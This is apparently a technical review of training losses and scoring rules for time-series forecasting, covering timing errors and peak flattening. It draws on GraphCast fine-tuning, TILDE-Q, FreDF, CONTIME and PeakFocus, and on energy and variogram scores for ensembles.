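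A derivation for a single sine wave gives the best amplitude under each loss. Suppose the outcome has amplitude A, and the forecast has amplitude B and a phase error φ. Averaged over a full cycle, the losses are

$$\text{MSE}=\tfrac12(B-A)^2+AB(1-\cos\varphi),$$
$$\text{adjusted}=\tfrac12(B-A)^2+\max(A^2,B^2)(1-\cos\varphi).$$

The MSE is lowest at $B=A\cos\varphi$, as before. When $B<A$, the derivative of the adjusted loss with respect to $B$ is $B-A$, which is negative, so raising $B$ lowers the loss. Above $A$, both parts of the loss rise. The adjusted loss is therefore lowest at $B=A$, whatever the phase error.

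The table gives both losses in units of $A^2$ for a phase error of 60 degrees.

| Forecast amplitude | MSE | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 A | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 A | 0.875 | 1.25 |

When the forecast amplitude B equals the true amplitude A, the two losses are equal, so the adjusted loss penalises a delay as heavily as MSE does. Under MSE, correcting the phase reduces the loss in proportion to B, so a network that has flattened a wave has little incentive to correct its delay. The adjusted loss keeps that incentive, because the reduction is the same for every B below A.

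The adjusted loss, unlike MSE, is also lower for a sharp forecast than for an averaged one. Suppose again that the peak is equally likely to come one step early, on time or one step late. If each frequency is treated separately, the expected adjusted loss per step is 1.67 for the sharp peak in the middle and 1.91 for the averaged hump.

However, neither has the lowest possible adjusted loss, which is 1.47, for the forecast (−0.4, −0.5, 2.4, 2.2, 2.4, −0.5, −0.4, 0.8). This forecast has the right amplitude at every frequency, but its fast waves don't line up with its slow ones to form a peak. Correct amplitudes are therefore necessary for a realistic forecast but don't guarantee one.

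### Sharper forecasts from GraphCast

Subich and colleagues used the adjusted loss to fine-tune GraphCast, which had already been trained. They began with six-hour forecasts and lengthened them in stages to 72 hours. This took about 26 GPU-days, whereas training a weather model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested on data from 2022.

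Subich and colleagues compared the models by effective resolution, the finest scale at which a model still behaves realistically. In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast had lost a quarter of the real energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km and more than that at finer scales. The fine-tuned model had no such cutoff, but its long forecasts had too much energy at wavelengths below about 160 km, so they took that as its effective resolution. Garg and colleagues call this a larger improvement than any change of architecture in the literature. But the ratio between the two wavelengths is only a rough measure of the gain, because the first is where the original model loses detail and the second is where the fine-tuned model adds noise.

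Training on longer forecasts also mattered. After fine-tuning on six-hour forecasts alone, the model had excess energy at scales of about 450 km and smaller, and its longer forecasts had less skill at every scale.

The original and fine-tuned versions of GraphCast both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its real position five days ahead, but the original made it far too weak. Across the tropical cyclones of summer 2022, the original model's storms were too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. The fine-tuned model's storms were about as strong as those in the weather analysis used as its starting data, which were themselves weaker than observed. The two models had equivalent position errors, so fine-tuning improved the storms' strength but not their positions.

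At North American weather stations, the original model's five-day forecasts of surface wind were too weak at every percentile, especially in summer, while the fine-tuned model's winds matched the analysis. Fine-tuning hardly changed the forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground. The original model had barely smoothed these temperatures because they depend strongly on elevation, which the model always receives as input.

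### The cost in ordinary error

By the amplitude rule, restoring a forecast to full amplitude multiplies the lowest possible MSE by $2/(1+\rho)$, where ρ is the correlation between forecast and outcome. This raises the MSE by about 5% when ρ is 0.9 and by 25% when ρ is 0.6, and nearly doubles it when the forecast has almost no skill.

Subich and colleagues didn't report the squared error of individual forecasts, so their results don't show whether it increased for GraphCast. They scored groups of nine forecasts, started 12 hours apart and all valid for the same time. The squared error of the group average changed little, but averaging smooths the forecasts again and hides much of any increase in their individual errors.

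They also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to a group of forecasts and is better when lower. The fine-tuned model had a better CRPS for most variables and lead times, but its score for precipitation was worse at short lead times and only slightly better at long ones. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is local and never negative, so it doesn't resemble the random waves that the loss assumes. Single load peaks and flood crests are also local and never negative, which is a reason for caution in using the loss on them.

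They repeated the fine-tuning with MSE and with MAE to separate the effect of the loss from that of extra training. The table gives the CRPS at a lead time of 7.5 days.

| Model | Geopotential, 500 hPa | Temperature, 850 hPa | Humidity, 700 hPa | Wind, 850 hPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 162.5 | 1.003 | 0.652 | 1.904 |
| Fine-tuned on MSE | 155.7 | 0.949 | 0.652 | 1.886 |
| Fine-tuned on MAE | 155.4 | 0.947 | 0.624 | 1.859 |
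| Fine-tuned on adjusted loss | 153.3 | 0.935 | 0.634 | 1.882 |

For geopotential, which describes the large-scale flow, about three quarters of the gain came from the extra training alone. Across four variables and three lead times, MAE had the lowest CRPS in eight cases and the adjusted loss in four. The CRPS results are therefore weak evidence for the adjusted loss. The energy at fine scales is better evidence, because the networks fine-tuned on MSE and MAE remained too smooth.

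### Moving from weather maps to a single series

At a wavelength of 400 km, a global map contains about 200 separate waves, so the energy and coherence at that scale are averages over many values. A 24-step load forecast has only one wave at each frequency, so its amplitude varies a lot from day to day by chance. A modeller could pool neighbouring frequencies into bands to average over more values, but very broad bands would barely separate the scales. Subich and colleagues warn that without a split by scale, a model could compensate for missing fine detail by exaggerating the slow waves. They also expect the loss to help only where the groups of frequencies are meaningful, as they are in weather and turbulence.

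A loss that compared only amplitudes would not penalise any delay, but it would also give a perfect score to a forecast with the right amplitudes and scrambled phases. According to Subich and colleagues, the loss for NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines machine learning with conventional physics, applies MSE to a smoothed version of the forecast and, at short scales, compares only amplitudes. This penalises large displacements and tolerates small ones. But NeuralGCM also simulates the air's movement with physical equations, which should create fine detail even without this loss, so its sharper forecasts don't show how well the loss works.

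### TILDE-Q's three terms

Lee and colleagues designed TILDE-Q to tolerate three kinds of difference between forecast and outcome: a constant error in level, a shift in time, and a constant factor in height. Each has its own term in the loss.

The level term uses the softmax function $e^{d_t}/\sum_s e^{d_s}$ to turn the forecast errors $d_t$ at each step into positive shares that add up to 1. It then penalises the differences between these shares and 1/k. If every error is the same, all the shares are 1/k and the term is zero, so it doesn't penalise a forecast that is 1 too high at every step.

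The Fourier term compares complex coefficients, each of which stores a wave's amplitude and phase together, like the length and direction of an arrow. The term selects the outcome's dominant frequencies, those with coefficients larger than $\sqrt{k}$, and always keeps at least $\sqrt{k}$ of them. At these frequencies, it penalises the difference between the forecast's coefficient and the outcome's. At all others, it penalises the size of the forecast's coefficient, to suppress noise.

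The correlation term computes the normalised correlation between the forecast and the outcome at every lag, then compares these values with the outcome's autocorrelation. Normalising removes any constant scale factor, so this term does not penalise a forecast that is half the right height but otherwise correct.

In their experiments, Lee and colleagues weighted the level and Fourier terms at 0.5 each and the correlation term at 0.01.

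### Does TILDE-Q tolerate a shift?

The table shows the three terms computed for the eight-step example, using absolute values throughout and an unscaled Fourier transform. In the level term, the error is the outcome minus the forecast.

| Forecast | Level term | Fourier term | Correlation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 7.2 | 0 |
| One step late | 9.8 | 26.8 | 2.0 |
| Two steps late | 12.2 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
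| On time, half height | 5.5 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Flat | 11.4 | 24.8 | undefined |

Every term rises with the delay. The difference between complex coefficients depends on their phases, so a late wave is penalized even when its height is right. The correlation term rises because shifting the forecast by one step shifts the correlation curve by one lag. This happens even with a pure sine wave, although Lee and colleagues say the term is unaffected by shifts in that case. In an appendix, they concede that the Fourier term is not perfectly shift-invariant and give this as one reason for adding the correlation term.

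Like MSE, the Fourier term ranks the flat forecast ahead of the forecast that is one step late. It also penalises the perfect forecast, because two of the example's fast waves fall below the threshold. Removing those waves brings the term to zero but lowers the peak from 4 to 3.1, so the term can flatten an event even when its timing is certain.

The level term depends on the order of subtraction, which the formula doesn't specify. With forecast minus outcome, the flat forecast's penalty falls from 11.4 to 3.9 and the late forecasts' penalties don't change, so the flat forecast beats the late ones by a wide margin. Anyone using TILDE-Q should check the sign in the implementation.

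### TILDE-Q's results

Lee and colleagues trained eight forecasting networks on six datasets, including electricity, traffic, weather and illness, using either MSE or TILDE-Q as the loss. The table shows how much TILDE-Q lowered the MSE, averaged over the datasets.

| Backbone | Reduction in MSE |
|---|---|
| iTransformer | 2.1% |
| PatchTST | 2.4% |
| TimesNet | 3.3% |
| FEDformer | 3.4% |
| DLinear | 4.5% |
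| Autoformer | 5.7% |
| NSformer | 7.0% |
| Crossformer | 8.9% |

Reductions of 4% to 22% on the weekly illness data contributed a lot to these averages. On hourly traffic, the reduction for iTransformer was 0.5%. These comparisons cover only MSE and MAE, so they don't show whether the timing or shape of the forecasts improved.

Lee and colleagues measured timing in the small recurrent network they also used to retest DILATE. Compared with MSE training, TILDE-Q lowered the Temporal Distortion Index by 9% on heartbeats and 3% on traffic but raised it by 11% on the synthetic data. The DTW cost fell by 6% on the synthetic data and by less than 1% on the other two. In that test, TILDE-Q was therefore a safer replacement for MSE than DILATE, but the evidence that it improves timing is weak.

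### Losses for dependence between steps

Other frequency losses address a different problem, the correlation between errors at different time steps. If demand is higher than forecast at six o'clock, it will probably be higher than forecast at seven too, but MSE treats the two errors as unrelated. *FreDF* (2024) proves that this makes MSE biased relative to the likelihood of the data, which measures how probable a forecast makes the outcome.

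The proposed remedy is to compare forecast and outcome in the frequency domain, where the components of a long, stable series are almost uncorrelated. In weather data, about 37.5% of the correlations between future steps exceeded 0.3, given the past. After the Fourier transform, about 3.6% of the correlations between components exceeded even 0.1.

A squared loss on Fourier coefficients is equivalent to MSE, because by Parseval's theorem the sum of squared differences between correctly scaled coefficients equals the sum of squared errors over the time steps. *FreDF* uses absolute differences instead, explaining that slow waves are much larger than fast ones and would dominate a squared loss.

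Training iTransformer with this frequency loss instead of MSE lowered its test MSE by 2.7% to 8.2% on four datasets. Combining the two losses gave little further improvement. The frequency loss differs from MSE in both its domain and its use of absolute values, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference helped.

Another experiment suggests that the absolute values matter. Applying the transform across variables instead of across time lowered the MSE by 4.8% on one dataset, 2.5% on a second and 0.9% on a third. The transform across time lowered it by 5.5%, 3.4% and 2.6%. *FreDF* attributes the gains from the transform across variables to correlation between variables. But that transform doesn't separate the time steps, so part of the gain may come from the absolute values alone.

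Despite its bias, MSE has the same target as a likelihood that accounts for correlations between the errors. If the errors are normally distributed with known correlations, the conditional mean is the best forecast under both. Accounting for the correlations can help a network reach that target with less data. In one test on the temperature of an electricity transformer, the frequency loss with 30% of the training data did about as well as MSE with all of it. But when the timing of a peak is uncertain, the conditional mean is still lower and wider than the actual peak.

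The absolute Fourier loss also produces the hump. When the example's peak is equally likely to come early, on time or late, the best forecast under this loss is a plateau between 2.1 and 2.2, slightly higher than the best forecast under MSE but still about half the real height. The next table compares the losses on forecasts whose timing is known.

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | Absolute Fourier loss | Adjusted loss |
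|---|---|---|---|
| One step late | 20 | 11.7 | 20 |
| One step late, 4/9 height | 14.4 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| One step late, almost zero height | 18 | 11.3 | 38 |
| On time, half height | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

Like squared error, the absolute Fourier loss is lower for an almost flat forecast than for a late forecast at full amplitude, and lowest for a late forecast with reduced amplitude.

*Time-o1* (2025) replaces sine waves with patterns learned from the training data. According to Wang and colleagues, it uses principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated patterns for sequences of exactly the required length. The Fourier transform's patterns are only approximately uncorrelated unless the sequence is very long. The analysis needs a pass over the entire training set, which can take a lot of computation if the set is very large. On weather data with an input of 96 steps, the average MSE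 fell from 0.269 to 0.250 for iTransformer and from 0.270 to 0.257 for PatchTST.

Wang and colleagues also point out that the theory behind both methods guarantees only that the components are uncorrelated overall, while the likelihood argument needs them to be uncorrelated given the past. Experiments suggest that this condition often holds. Their survey classifies both methods as likelihood estimation, separately from losses that align shapes, such as soft-DTW and DILATE. The patterns from principal component analysis are perpendicular, so using them also leaves the total squared error unchanged and does not reduce the penalty for a late event that has the right shape.

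### The optimisation-bias theory

*The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025) generalises the argument to all pointwise losses. It defines optimisation bias as the information lost by treating the steps of a sequence as independent. For a stable series with normally distributed noise, each extra step adds about

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{\text{variance of the series}}{\text{variance of the best one-step forecast error}}.$$

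The bias therefore grows with the horizon and with how predictable the series is. For a simple series, it is about 0.83 per step when neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 when the correlation is 0.5.

This leads to what the paper calls a paradox: pointwise training does worst on the most predictable series. In its experiments, a transformer trained on MSE fitted a pure sine wave worse, relative to the best linear forecast, than a noisy version of the same wave. In a larger test, the ratio of the network's error to the best linear forecast's error rose as the predictable part of the series grew.

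The rising ratio doesn't show that the loss is the cause. If a network missed the same small share of a sine wave as the wave grew, the ratio would also rise, because the missed amount would grow while the best possible error stayed fixed. Stronger evidence comes from a plotted example in which networks trained on MSE distorted simple periodic signals, while networks trained on the signals' Fourier amplitudes and phases reproduced them cleanly.

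But this can't be an unavoidable limit of MSE. The past of a pure sine wave determines its future, so the correct wave is the only forecast with an MSE of zero. The theory measures dependence between future steps without conditioning on the past values the network receives. The experiments therefore show that MSE can make a periodic signal hard to learn, even though the correct forecast minimizes it.

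Because a squared Fourier loss equals MSE, *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* also uses absolute differences. Its "harmonised" loss multiplies the error at each frequency by a weight that grows with how large the outcome's wave usually is at that frequency. The likelihood argument would instead give large, variable waves less weight, but the harmonised weights restore some of the emphasis on strong cycles that is lost when absolute differences replace squared ones.

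On iTransformer, the harmonised loss lowered the MSE by an average of 5.2% and the MAE by 5.0% across 11 datasets. Across five backbones and six datasets, it lowered the error in 55 of 60 comparisons and tied in two. These are pointwise scores, so they don't show whether peaks moved closer to the right time. With a positive weight at every frequency, the harmonised loss penalises a wave that has the right height but arrives late, just as the unweighted version does.

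## Losses on slopes, peaks and local patches

A training loss can also target timing or shape without a warping path or a Fourier transform. It can compare the slopes of forecast and outcome, give extra weight to the steps around a peak, or compare short stretches of the two series. Most such losses still penalise a late event, and a slope penalty does so more heavily than MSE. The exception is PeakFocus, a model for electricity load, whose loss reduces the penalty for a peak that is one step off.

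### A penalty on the slope

Jhin and colleagues built their forecasting model, CONTIME, to cure prediction delay. They name two causes of it. A model may be slow to take in the relevant past values, and training on MSE leaves it poor at adjusting to sudden changes. CONTIME combines a new network with a new loss. The network is a recurrent one that keeps a running summary of the past. The summary changes continuously in time, so the network can compute the rate at which its own forecast is changing. The loss is

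$$L=\alpha\,\text{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\beta\,\text{MSE}\!\left(\Delta y,\tfrac{d\hat y}{dt}\right),$$

where $\Delta y$ is the change in the outcome since the previous step. The derivative measures how the forecast at a fixed lead time changes as time moves on, which is the slope of the curve in a rolling plot.

Most networks have no such derivative, but a modeller can use the differences between neighbouring forecast steps instead. In the eight-step example, the outcome (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0) changes by (0,0,1,3,−3,−1,0,0), and the forecast that is one step late changes by (0,0,0,1,3,−3,−1,0). At step 5 the forecast rises by 3 while the outcome falls by 3, which adds 36 to the squared slope error.

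| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | Sum of squared slope errors |
|---|---|---|
| One step late | 20 | 46 |
| Two steps late | 34 | 52 |
| On time, half height | 4.5 | 5 |
| On time, 1 too high throughout | 8 | 1 |
| Flat | 18 | 20 |

The slope penalty therefore penalizes a shift more heavily than squared error does. The late forecast's error is 2.3 times the flat forecast's, compared with 1.1 times under squared error. The slope penalty also favors shrinking the late copy more. The best height for the copy is 4/9 (about 44%) of the real one under squared error, 38% with α at 0.9 and β at 0.1, a common setting in CONTIME, and zero under the slope error alone.

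The penalty also doesn't change the ideal forecast. The expected squared slope error is lowest at the average slope, and the conditional mean has that slope at every step. Any weighted sum of MSE and squared slope error is therefore lowest at the conditional mean, so a peak with uncertain timing is still forecast as a low, wide hump. The penalty can only help a network get closer to that forecast when data and training are limited.

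### Whether CONTIME's gain comes from the loss

Jhin and colleagues tested CONTIME on the share prices of Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on exchange rates and on weather readings, at horizons of 24, 36, 48 and 60 steps. Among seven models, CONTIME had the lowest TDI in 22 of the 24 comparisons and the lowest or joint lowest MSE in 19, but the lowest DTW in only nine.

They trained their own network with and without the slope penalty on two datasets, but did not add the penalty to any other network. They also tried replacing the slope penalty with a smoothed TDI penalty, like the timing term in DILATE. The table shows errors averaged over the four horizons and also includes PatchTST, a widely used transformer trained on MSE.

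| Model and loss | Amazon: TDI | DTW | MSE | Exchange rates: TDI | DTW | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, MSE | 7.90 | 2.33 | 0.210 | 7.17 | 1.40 | 0.085 |
| CONTIME, MSE only | 7.28 | 2.25 | 0.208 | 5.18 | 2.00 | 0.141 |
| CONTIME, MSE and TDI penalty | 5.84 | 4.00 | 0.746 | 4.52 | 3.68 | 0.569 |
| CONTIME, MSE and slope penalty | 5.97 | 2.15 | 0.202 | 4.52 | 1.48 | 0.084 |

The slope penalty lowered the TDI at every horizon, by 7% to 26%. On the Amazon data, the slope penalty accounts for about two thirds of CONTIME's advantage over PatchTST in TDI, and the network for the rest. On exchange rates, the network accounts for about three quarters of the advantage. The slope penalty did about as well on timing as the TDI penalty, without the TDI penalty's large increase in MSE.

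At the longest horizon, the slope penalty raised both MSE and DTW on both datasets. On exchange rates, CONTIME's network had a much higher MSE than PatchTST when both were trained on MSE. Adding the penalty removed that gap, which suggests that the network had trained badly without it and that some of the improvement came from correcting this.

The settings also suggest that the network matters more on some datasets. Jhin and colleagues chose a β of 0.001 at every horizon for Microsoft shares and for weather, with α between 0.8 and 1. The slope penalty had almost no influence on those two datasets unless the slope errors were hundreds of times larger than the errors in level.

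In an extra test on the temperature of an electricity transformer, CONTIME's TDI was 28% lower than PatchTST's, but its MSE was 28% higher. None of the comparisons includes a persistence forecast, which is hard to beat on share prices and exchange rates, so they don't show whether any of the models had skill on those series.

*Modeling Temporal Dependencies within the Target for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests the loss more cleanly by adding it to six existing networks, using differences between neighbouring steps, on seven datasets. The weight on the slope term depends on how often the forecast moves in the wrong direction. Depending on the network, the average forecast error fell by 1.5% to 9.2% and the error in the step-to-step changes by 4.6% to 15.8%. The loss can therefore help without CONTIME's network. But a flatter forecast can also lower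 the slope error, so these figures don't show that the delay shrank.

### Predicting when the peak comes and how high it is

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PeakFocus*, split the task for electricity load. Their network has two outputs, a load forecast and a probability of a peak at each hour. An algorithm first marks the peaks in the real load, which are local maxima with no higher value in the next few hours. Each peak then gets a small window of weights, 1 at the peak hour, 0.61 one hour either side and 0 elsewhere. The loss has three parts:

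- the ordinary MSE of the load forecast, with a weight of 0.2
- the MSE after multiplying both forecast and outcome by the window weights, with a weight of 0.4
- the cross-entropy between the predicted peak probabilities and the window weights, with a weight of 0.4. This is the usual loss for training a network to predict probabilities.

The table applies the two parts that concern the load forecast to the eight-step example, using sums instead of averages.

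| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | Error inside the window | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, half height | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| One step late | 20 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Flat | 18 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| Two steps late | 34 | 16.4 | 13.4 |

The forecast that is one step late now has a lower loss than the flat one, because the window leaves out the false alarm at step 6 and gives less weight to the error at step 5. The one-step delay still adds to the loss, and a forecast that is two steps late again has a higher loss than the flat one.

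The window can't sharpen the forecast of a peak whose timing is uncertain. If the peak is equally likely to come one step early, on time or one step late, the best load forecast under these two parts is a plateau of 2.4, only slightly higher than the hump under MSE. The second output is more useful here. Its best probabilities are 0.54, 0.74 and 0.54 at steps 3 to 5, so the program reports a peak at step 4, which is within one step of all three possible peaks. If seven steps were equally likely, the highest probability would be 0.32, below the threshold of 0.4 that Yu and colleagues use, and the program would report no peak.

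To score a forecast, they match each predicted peak with a real one at most an hour away. The F1 score combines the share of real peaks that the model found with the share of predicted peaks that were real, and is 1 for a perfect forecast. The height error is the squared error over matched peaks only. They used hourly load from a regional grid and from a public dataset of electricity consumers, and averaged the results of five training runs. The table compares PeakFocus with the other model that had the highest F1 score on each dataset, which was a standard Transformer on the grid data and PatchTST on the consumer data.

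| Data and horizon | F1: PeakFocus / other | Height error: PeakFocus / other | MSE: PeakFocus / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 14 days | 0.756 / 0.708 | 0.264 / 0.311 | 0.221 / 0.260 |
| Grid, 30 days | 0.759 / 0.721 | 0.317 / 0.402 | 0.262 / 0.347 |
| Consumers, 14 days | 0.747 / 0.737 | 0.969 / 1.111 | 0.443 / 0.458 |
| Consumers, 30 days | 0.731 / 0.726 | 1.221 / 1.068 | 0.641 / 0.531 |

On the grid data, PeakFocus was better on every measure. On the consumer data, its lead in timing was tiny and its forecasts of size were weak. At 30 days, it had the largest height error of the nine models. SegRNN, a recurrent network, had nearly the same F1 score (0.724) with a 35% lower height error and a 36% lower MSE. Height errors are hard to compare between models, though, because each model is scored only on the peaks it found, and a model that finds few may find mostly easy ones.

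The F1 score barely changes between 14 and 30 days, although a forecast a month ahead has far less recent information. Much of the skill therefore probably comes from predicting the daily and weekly pattern. Yu and colleagues didn't include a seasonal-naive forecast, which would show how much of the score can be reached by repeating that pattern alone. A peak placed at random on the grid data would match a real one about 21% of the time.

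Most of the rival models in this table also trained on the three-part loss, so the table mainly compares networks. To test the loss, Yu and colleagues trained PeakFocus on MSE alone, and its F1 score on the grid data fell by more than 40%. The test itself may cause part of that drop, because removing the third part of the loss leaves the peak probabilities without a target. On the grid data, the loss also raised the F1 scores of all seven other networks they tried. On the consumer data, it helped most of them but slightly hurt the Transformer and CycleNet, which already has a component for regular cycles.

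The soft edges of the window matter too. When Yu and colleagues weighted every hour in the window equally, the F1 score on the consumer data fell to about zero.

### Comparing short patches

Kudrat, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Patch-wise Structural Loss for Time Series Forecasting*, cut forecast and outcome into short overlapping stretches, or patches, and compare their statistics. A patch is half as long as the outcome's strongest cycle, up to a chosen limit. The loss adds three terms to MSE:

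- one minus the correlation between forecast and outcome within the patch
- a "variance" term, which turns the values in each patch into positive shares that add up to 1 and measures how much the two sets of shares differ
- the absolute difference between the two patch averages.

For the eight-step example, this rule gives patches of four steps that start at steps 1, 3 and 5.

| Forecast | Correlation term | Variance term | Mean term |
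|---|---|---|---|
| One step late | 0.39 | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| On time, half height | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Flat | undefined | 0.70 | 1.00 |

All three terms penalize the shift. The variance term penalizes it most, and even gives the flat forecast a lower loss than the late one. Despite its name, this term compares the shares step by step, so a peak in the wrong place adds heavily to the loss. The variances themselves would be the same however the values were ordered within a patch. Only the mean term can ignore a shift, and only when the event stays inside the patch. In the middle patch, the late forecast and the outcome both average 1.5.

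Kudrat and colleagues tested the patch loss on five networks, seven datasets and four horizons. It beat MSE training in 134 of 140 cases, judged only by MSE and MAE. The largest average gain was for DLinear, a simple linear model, whose MSE fell by 5.2%. With the iTransformer network, the patch loss also did slightly better than TILDE-Q and FreDF. On one transformer-temperature dataset, the average MSE was 0.396 with the patch loss, 0.405 with TILDE-Q, 0.404 with FreDF and 0.408 with MSE training. Gaps this small are sensitive to tuning, and Kudrat and colleagues tuned two settings of their loss that MSE training doesn't have.

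Their ablations suggest that the patches matter most. On another transformer-temperature dataset, DLinear had an average MSE of 0.417 when trained with the full loss and 0.445 when trained with MSE. Computing the three terms over the whole horizon instead of on patches raised the error from 0.417 to 0.445. Dropping either the correlation or the variance term raised it to about 0.443, and dropping the mean term raised it to 0.423.

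### Comparing trend and season

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DBLoss*, split both forecast and outcome into a trend and a remainder, which they call the season. The trend is an exponential moving average:

$$\text{trend}_t=a\,y_t+(1-a)\,\text{trend}_{t-1}.$$

The loss uses squared differences for the season and absolute differences for the trend, then rescales the trend part to match the size of the season part. As a result, the reported loss always equals the season part, however large the trend error is, so a modeller has to track the trend error separately.

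Both parts still compare forecast and outcome at the same step, so the loss penalizes a shift. In the eight-step example with a = 0.3, the trend part is lower for the forecast that is one step late (2.4) than for the flat one (5.0), because smoothing spreads the event over later steps. The season part keeps the sharp peak and is higher for the late forecast (12.8) than for the flat one (8.7).

Qiu and colleagues replaced MSE with this loss in four networks. Averaged over seven datasets, MSE fell by 1% to 3%, depending on the network, and MAE by 3% to 6%. The larger gain in MAE is expected, because the loss uses absolute differences. On solar power, MAE fell by 7% to 12% for three of the networks, while their MSE stayed the same or rose. This suggests that the forecasts moved from the mean of the possible outcomes towards the median.

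### Other meanings of "alignment"

Some papers use "alignment" to mean something unrelated to the timing of events. In *DistDF* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), it means matching the distribution of forecasts to the distribution of outcomes. In *AliO* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026), it means that successive forecasts for the same moment agree with each other, so a model that always forecasts the daily peak two hours late can be perfectly aligned in this sense.

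## Forecasting several possible timings

When the timing of a peak is uncertain, a forecaster who can issue only one trajectory has to choose between a low, wide hump that averages the possible outcomes and a full-size peak that is probably at the wrong time. Part of the trade-off between timing and amplitude errors therefore comes from issuing a single trajectory rather than from the loss function.

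Suppose again that the peak in the eight-step example is equally likely to come one step early, on time or one step late. The forecaster can issue all three futures, (0,1,4,1,0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1,4,1,0,0), each with a probability of one third. A reader can then see that the peak will certainly reach 4 but may come a step early or late. Weather forecasters call such a set an ensemble, and wind-power forecasters often call its members scenarios.

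### Why quantiles for each step are not enough

Many probabilistic forecasters issue quantiles instead, such as the load that demand has a 90% chance of staying below. They compute the quantiles separately for each step and plot them as curves. The table gives three of these curves for the example, and all three are exactly right at every step.

| Quantile | Values |
|---|---|
| 10% | (0,0,0,1,0,0,0,0) |
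| Median | (0,0,1,1,1,0,0,0) |
| 90% | (0,1,4,4,4,1,0,0) |

None of the curves is a possible outcome. The median has no peak, and the 90% curve has a plateau three steps long. To keep the load at 1 or below, a battery has to supply 3 units in every possible future. Planning from the median curve would give 0 units, and planning from the 90% curve would give 9.

The quantiles also leave out how the steps depend on one another. If a program draws a value for each step independently from the correct distributions, only about 5% of its trajectories match one of the three possible futures. About 30% have no peak of 4, and 26% have two or three. Ziel and Berk (2019) point out in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* that, in general, distributions or quantiles for the individual steps don't fully describe the distribution of the whole path.

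### Scoring a set of trajectories

A score for probabilistic forecasts should reward a forecaster for issuing the true distribution. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score proper if no forecast does better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse on average.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is strictly proper for a single step. The energy score extends it to a whole path:

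$$ES=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two trajectories drawn independently from the forecast, and the double bars denote the Euclidean distance between two paths, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The first term penalises trajectories that are far from the outcome, and the second rewards trajectories that differ from each other. For a one-step forecast, the score equals the CRPS. If the forecast is a single trajectory, the second term is zero and the score is the distance to the outcome. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) therefore recommends the energy score for comparing single forecasts directly with ensembles, and notes that it has the same unit as the series.

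The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) introduced in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, compares the differences between steps instead of the values themselves:

$$VS=\sum_{i,j}\left(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\right)^2.$$

Common choices for p are 0.5 and 1. The table gives the average scores in the example over the three equally likely outcomes, with p = 0.5. Lower is better in every column.

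| Forecast | CRPS per step | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three sharp trajectories | 0.36 | 1.64 | 20.3 |
| Right distribution at each step, steps independent | 0.36 | 1.91 | 22.0 |
| The three trajectories, each one step late | 0.53 | 2.31 | 29.2 |
| The three trajectories, each 1 too high throughout | 1.03 | 3.09 | 20.3 |
| Averaged hump alone | 0.67 | 2.84 | 30.5 |
| Sharp middle peak alone | 0.67 | 2.98 | 33.4 |

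The CRPS doesn't distinguish the three sharp trajectories from the independently sampled steps, because it scores each step separately. The energy score and the variogram score both do. But the variogram score doesn't detect an error that is the same at every step, because adding a constant to a trajectory doesn't change the differences within it. It is proper but not strictly proper, so it has to be paired with a score that measures the level.

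Both scores also penalise an ensemble that is consistently late, by 41% for the energy score and 44% for the variogram score. But the energy score compares paths step by step, like squared error, so it gives no credit for a near miss in time. Among single forecasts, both scores still rank the hump ahead of the sharp peak.

### How well the scores detect wrong dependence

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, argued that the energy score hardly responds to errors in the forecast dependence between values. If the values are normally distributed and perfectly correlated, a forecast that treats them as independent scores at most 7.4% worse with two values and less than 15% worse with any number of values. If two values have a true correlation of 0.8, forecasting a correlation of 0.4 makes the score less than 2% worse. Errors in the mean change the score far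 more. In the eight-step example, where the values are not normally distributed, assuming independence makes the score 16% worse.

Scheuerer and Hamill designed the variogram score to respond more strongly to correlations, and found that it did so in simulations and for wind speeds at five wind parks in Colorado. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) compared scores in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, using simulations built from historical commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates. The variogram score with p = 0.5 did better overall than the energy score and two other versions of the variogram score.

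Ziel and Berk disagree with Pinson and Tastu. They point out that a percentage change alone is not very informative, because a small difference can be easy to detect if it hardly varies from one forecast to the next. They therefore used the Diebold-Mariano test, which compares the average difference between two forecasts' scores with its random variation, and found that the energy score detected wrong dependence comparatively well.

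The eight-step example supports them. The energy score ranks the three sharp trajectories above the independent steps whichever of the three outcomes occurs. The variogram score ranks the independent steps higher when the peak comes at the middle time, and gets the ranking right only on average. But this is a toy case, and Alexander and colleagues' simulations, based on real data, support the opposite conclusion, so it is sensible to report both scores.

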